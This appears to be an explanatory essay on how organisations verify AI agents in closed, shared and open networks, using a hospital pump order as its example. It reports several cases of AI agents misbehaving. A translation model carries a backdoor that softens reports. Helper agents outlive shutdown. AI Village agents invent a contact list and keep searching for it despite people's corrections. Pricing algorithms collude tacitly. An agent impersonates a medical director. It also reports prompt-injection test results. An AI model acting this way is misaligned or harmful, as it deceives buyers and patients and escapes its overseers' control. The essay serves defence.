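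Monitoring actions also wouldn't reveal the backdoor in Polyglot-L, since a softened translation involves the same actions as a faithful one. The hospital could look for it by sending the translator two copies of a failed test report that differ only in the manufacturer's name. If the translations for one manufacturer are consistently milder across many pairs, something is wrong. Reports with decimal commas and known answers would test for the other error. As with replays, these reports should look like ordinary orders.

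Even a perfect translation can't show that the pumps work, but the hospital can measure the flow of a few when they arrive. If all 200 drift by 12%, testing one is enough to detect it. If only 20 are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 66% chance of including at least one faulty pump.

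## Which proofs work in closed, shared and open networks

The proofs the hospital can get depend partly on who governs the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues divide networks of agents by how much governance the parties share. In a closed network, one organisation governs every agent. In a shared network, several organisations follow common rules. In an open network, strangers meet and no authority governs both sides.

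The hospital's purchasing agent may use all three kinds of network in one afternoon. It asks the warehouse agent how many pumps are in stock, gets a quotation from a supplier in a purchasing network, and finds an unknown manufacturer on the web.

| Question | Proof | Closed network | Shared network | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the sender's bytes? | Signature | Hospital's own keys | Members' registered keys | Works, but the key could be anyone's |
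| Who sent them? | Certificate | Hospital issues it | Member or operator issues it | Needs an issuer the hospital already accepts |
| With what authority? | Delegated credential | Finance department sets the limits | Supplier signs limits in agreed terms | Only as good as the proof of who the supplier is |
| Which model? | Replay, cryptographic proof or signed weights hash | Staff can inspect the server | Members can agree to provide evidence | Possible for public weights, hard for secret ones |
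| What machine and software? | Remote attestation | Hospital knows the expected values | Network can publish them | Weak if the stranger owns the server |
| Is the content right? | None | Hospital's own tests | Tests and a dispute process | Tests before payment |

### One organisation governs every agent

The hospital's IT department issues the keys for its own agents, keeps the registry, and decides which software and models they run. It can revoke a key in one place. It rarely needs a cryptographic proof of which model answered, because its staff can inspect the server.

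Even here, when the hospital shuts down an agent, any helper agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown automatically extend to the helpers, and that agents have a time limit in case it doesn't. Each agent also needs its own key, because if three agents sign with the same one, the signature doesn't identify which of them acted.

None of this shows that the agents are right. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. While looking for the list, another agent created an empty file named after it, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A valid signature on the file wouldn't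 have helped, but a record of who created it, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake.

Asking a second agent to confirm an answer gives less assurance than it seems to, because both agents may sign their approval of the same error. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

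### Several organisations share rules

The members of a purchasing network can agree on the rules, or a platform operator can set them. Either way, someone has to maintain a registry of members' keys or certificate issuers. Each member revokes its own agents' keys, and the operator can expel a member. The hospital can also stop accepting a member's messages without waiting for anyone else.

Members can also link their logs. Each member signs the record of what its own agents did, and a common identity system lets an investigator follow a job from one company to the next. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen otherwise. A compromised agent at one firm alters a revenue forecast, another firm's agent makes a large trade based on it, and neither firm's log contains the whole chain of events.

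Common rules can also settle matters that a signature can't. Two agents may sign a contract with a "deadline" field that one takes to mean the day the pumps leave the factory and the other the day they reach the hospital. The rules can define the term, set a cooling-off period for large orders and name someone to decide disputes.

The hospital still can't verify why a supplier chose its price. Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high just by watching each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. The hospital could therefore receive three validly signed quotations that are all inflated in the same way.

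### A simulated shared network

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated a shared network of eight organisations with no authority above them. Each organisation had its own certificate issuer and five agents in the roles of university offices, such as admissions and financial aid. In their design, organisations exchange only their issuers' public keys. A program outside the language models then applies five layers of checks:

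1. Identity: the request must carry a signature from the agent's key.
2. Trust: a member's issuer must have signed a current certificate for that key, and it may vouch only for its own organisation.
3. Attestation: the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) must match the approved versions.
4. Policy: whenever an agent uses a database, fixed rules block changes to another organisation's records, repeated transactions, and bulk reads from the financial aid office.
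5. Accountability: a signed, tamper-evident log records every allowed action.

The first four layers can block an action, and the fifth only records it. Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks on two of the organisations. They tried five wordings of each attack on five models, all small or old by late 2026, and repeated each combination three times. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

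| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with the four blocking layers |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| An impostor presents a certificate the network doesn't recognise | 53% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an old transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
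| Data contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Nguyen and Husain ran 11 of the 14 attacks at every step, and the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%. For the other three attacks, they inferred some results from how the checks work. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

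The scores of 100% are unsurprising, because a program that compares the running model with an approved name will always notice a different name. The overall score also depends on the choice of attacks and would have been lower with more prompt injections. The prompt injection result is the most useful one for the hospital. Four layers of valid proofs made no difference to this attack. Without them, the outcome depended heavily on the model, as two models never resisted the hidden instruction and another resisted it 93% of the time.

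The simulation also checked keys, certificates and software only where a request entered the network. When a request moved on to another organisation, the simulation checked only whether that partner had been revoked, though the database rules still applied. In the pump order, this would mean checking the buyer's request and the hospital's own purchasing agent, but not which model the supplier's or translator's agent was running. Nguyen and Husain write that a real deployment should repeat the checks at every step.

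Their released software also relies on the machine that runs an agent to report which model the agent uses, so a dishonest translation company could falsely report Polyglot-L. Closing this gap requires hardware attestation, which they haven't built.

### Strangers with no common authority

Some proofs work just as well between strangers. A signature can show that the same key signed this quotation and last month's, and a cryptographic proof that Polyglot-L produced a translation is valid no matter who ran the model.

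Nothing reliably links the key to an accountable company. Ko and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a drug company's agent poses as a senior medical director and invents clinical guidelines, so that a hospital's agent recommends expensive drugs over equally good generics. If the hospital and the drug company have no issuer in common, the hospital can't easily check the claimed identity.

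Anyone can run a registry in an open network, and each issuer can revoke only the credentials it issued, so nobody can expel a fraudster from the network. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend treating every counterpart as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation can limit its agent to a narrow job with few permitted actions, but if it wants a more capable agent, it has to rely on voluntary standards and on registries it doesn't control.

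### What a missing signature means

How suspicious an unsigned message should look depends on how many honest senders sign theirs. Let *m* be the share of messages that are malicious, *s* the share of honest messages with a valid signature, and *a* the share of malicious messages with one. The probability that an unsigned message is malicious is

*m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)].

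The table gives the result when 1% of all messages are malicious:

| Honest messages with a signature | No malicious message has one | Half have one | 90% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 83% | 50% |

If only 20% of honest messages are signed, as might happen in an open network, a missing signature barely changes the original 1%. A hospital that rejected unsigned messages would lose 80% of the honest ones. In a closed network, the IT department can make nearly every agent sign, so an unsigned message deserves an immediate investigation.

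The other columns show what happens when attackers get valid credentials, for example by stealing a key, hijacking a supplier's agent or registering a real company. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages are malicious, and 90% of the malicious messages and 99.9% of the honest ones have valid signatures. About half of the unsigned messages would still be malicious, which is a good reason to stop them. But a rule against unsigned messages would let through the 9,000 malicious messages that have valid signatures.

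A missing signature is a warning sign only if honest senders sign more often than attackers do. If 20% of honest messages and 50% of malicious ones are signed, a signed message has a 2.5% chance of being malicious, about four times the chance for an unsigned one. This could happen if fraudsters adopt a new standard faster than small manufacturers do.

The hospital can do better than these averages by keeping a record for each sender. If a supplier has signed its last 200 quotations, an unsigned quotation from it is suspicious even when most other companies never sign.

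### New names and lost reputations

A signature from an unknown company would be better evidence if the company had a good reputation to lose. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when anyone can easily get a new name. A cheat can abandon a bad reputation and return as a newcomer, so established traders have reason to treat all newcomers poorly until they have "paid their dues". This can sustain cooperation, but honest newcomers are treated poorly too.

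Agents make it very easy to create new identities. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, the social network for agents, found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. Using many identities to pass as many independent parties is called a Sybil attack.

ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries on blockchains, shows how this can corrupt a reputation system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the standard's first months on three blockchains, where owners had registered more than 170,000 agents. Only 3–15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file and an address where others could contact them. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks, such as hardware attestations, but that registry wasn't yet running on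 any of the three blockchains.

Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, and an owner can get around this rule by opening a new account. The standard's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *A*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*T* − *nA*

moves the average to any target *T*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Submitting a rating typically cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

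Xiong and colleagues flagged 59–91% of reviewers on each blockchain as probable Sybils, because their accounts got their first money from a common source. This evidence is indirect, and some of these reviewers may be unrelated. But at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The amounts at stake were small, with a median of $0.70 in payments per agent on one blockchain. The hospital shouldn't use scores like these to choose a supplier for a €480,000 order.

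Basing ratings on payments makes them harder to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider through chains of payments that connect it to companies the buyer already trusts. Large numbers of payments among fake customers do little for their rating unless real payments link them to that trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers' purchases. The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, so the method's value for large orders is unknown.

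Reputation has limits even when nobody can change names. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A supplier could also deliver small orders reliably for a year and then disappear with one large payment. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems don't account for changes to an agent's code. A translation agent could keep its five-star record after its owner replaces the model that earned it.

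A bond gives even a newcomer something to lose. Suppose a supplier deposits an amount *B* with a neutral party, cheating would gain it *G*, and the chance of proving the fraud and seizing the bond is *p*. For a supplier with no reputation to protect, cheating has no expected profit only if

*pB* ≥ *G*.

If the hospital pays €480,000 in advance and *p* is 80%, the bond must be at least €600,000. Few small manufacturers could afford that. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees, which let others trust newcomers but exclude some honest traders who expect to earn little. If the hospital pays after delivery, the supplier has far less to gain from cheating and can post a much smaller bond.

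Verified owners solve a different part of the problem. If every agent's credential names a registered company, the hospital can count 90 agents as one supplier, and a ban on the company applies to them all. Friedman and Resnick also describe free names that their holders cannot replace, which would have a similar effect. A determined fraudster can still register another company, but that takes more time and money than creating a key. In exchange, honest companies and people give up some privacy.

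### An acceptance policy for the pump order

Before the hospital's agent places the full €480,000 order, it should require:

- the supplier's signature on the quotation, including the nonce from the hospital's request
- a credential from an accepted issuer that identifies the company, and the company's signed statement that its agent may offer this price
- a fresh revocation check when it places the order
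- a bank account from a list signed by the supplier's finance department, and a call to a known phone number before the first payment
- the laboratory's signed German report, which the hospital's own agent compares with the translation
- approval from a human buyer.

The agent doesn't need proof of which model made the translation, because it can check the result against the original. If the hospital has to rely on the translation alone, it should ask for a cryptographic proof or an attestation from a machine in an established cloud. An attestation from the translation company's own server is good enough for routine documents.

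The hospital can accept weaker evidence if it limits what it could lose. Suppose the small manufacturer with no certificate sends an unsigned quotation. An agent with no authority to order can screen it and pass it to a buyer, who can order two pumps for €4,800 and pay after testing their flow. If the pumps work, the hospital can record the manufacturer's key, ask for signed quotations in future and gradually risk more.

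If the manufacturer insists on payment in advance, the calculation for unsigned messages gives a rough idea of the risk. With a 1.2% chance of fraud, the expected loss is about €60 on the trial order and €6,000 on the full one. At 17%, the expected losses are about €800 and €80,000.

The limit must also cover newcomers as a group. Otherwise, a fraudster with 100 identities could collect 100 advance payments of €4,800, which add up to the price of the full order. *AgentValve* (2026) similarly argues that a high reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose, so the payment system has to set that limit separately.

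Some evidence should lead to refusal whatever the price:

- a revoked key, a nonce the hospital has already accepted, or an offer beyond the agent's authority
- a signature that still fails after the supplier has resent the original file, since the first failure may only be due to reformatting
- a new bank account that only the sales agent vouches for
- a test report from a laboratory whose data the FDA rejects, even if its signature is valid.

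The agent should tell a refused supplier which check failed and how to reach a human buyer. An honest supplier can then renew an expired certificate and try again, or complain that a rule is too strict.
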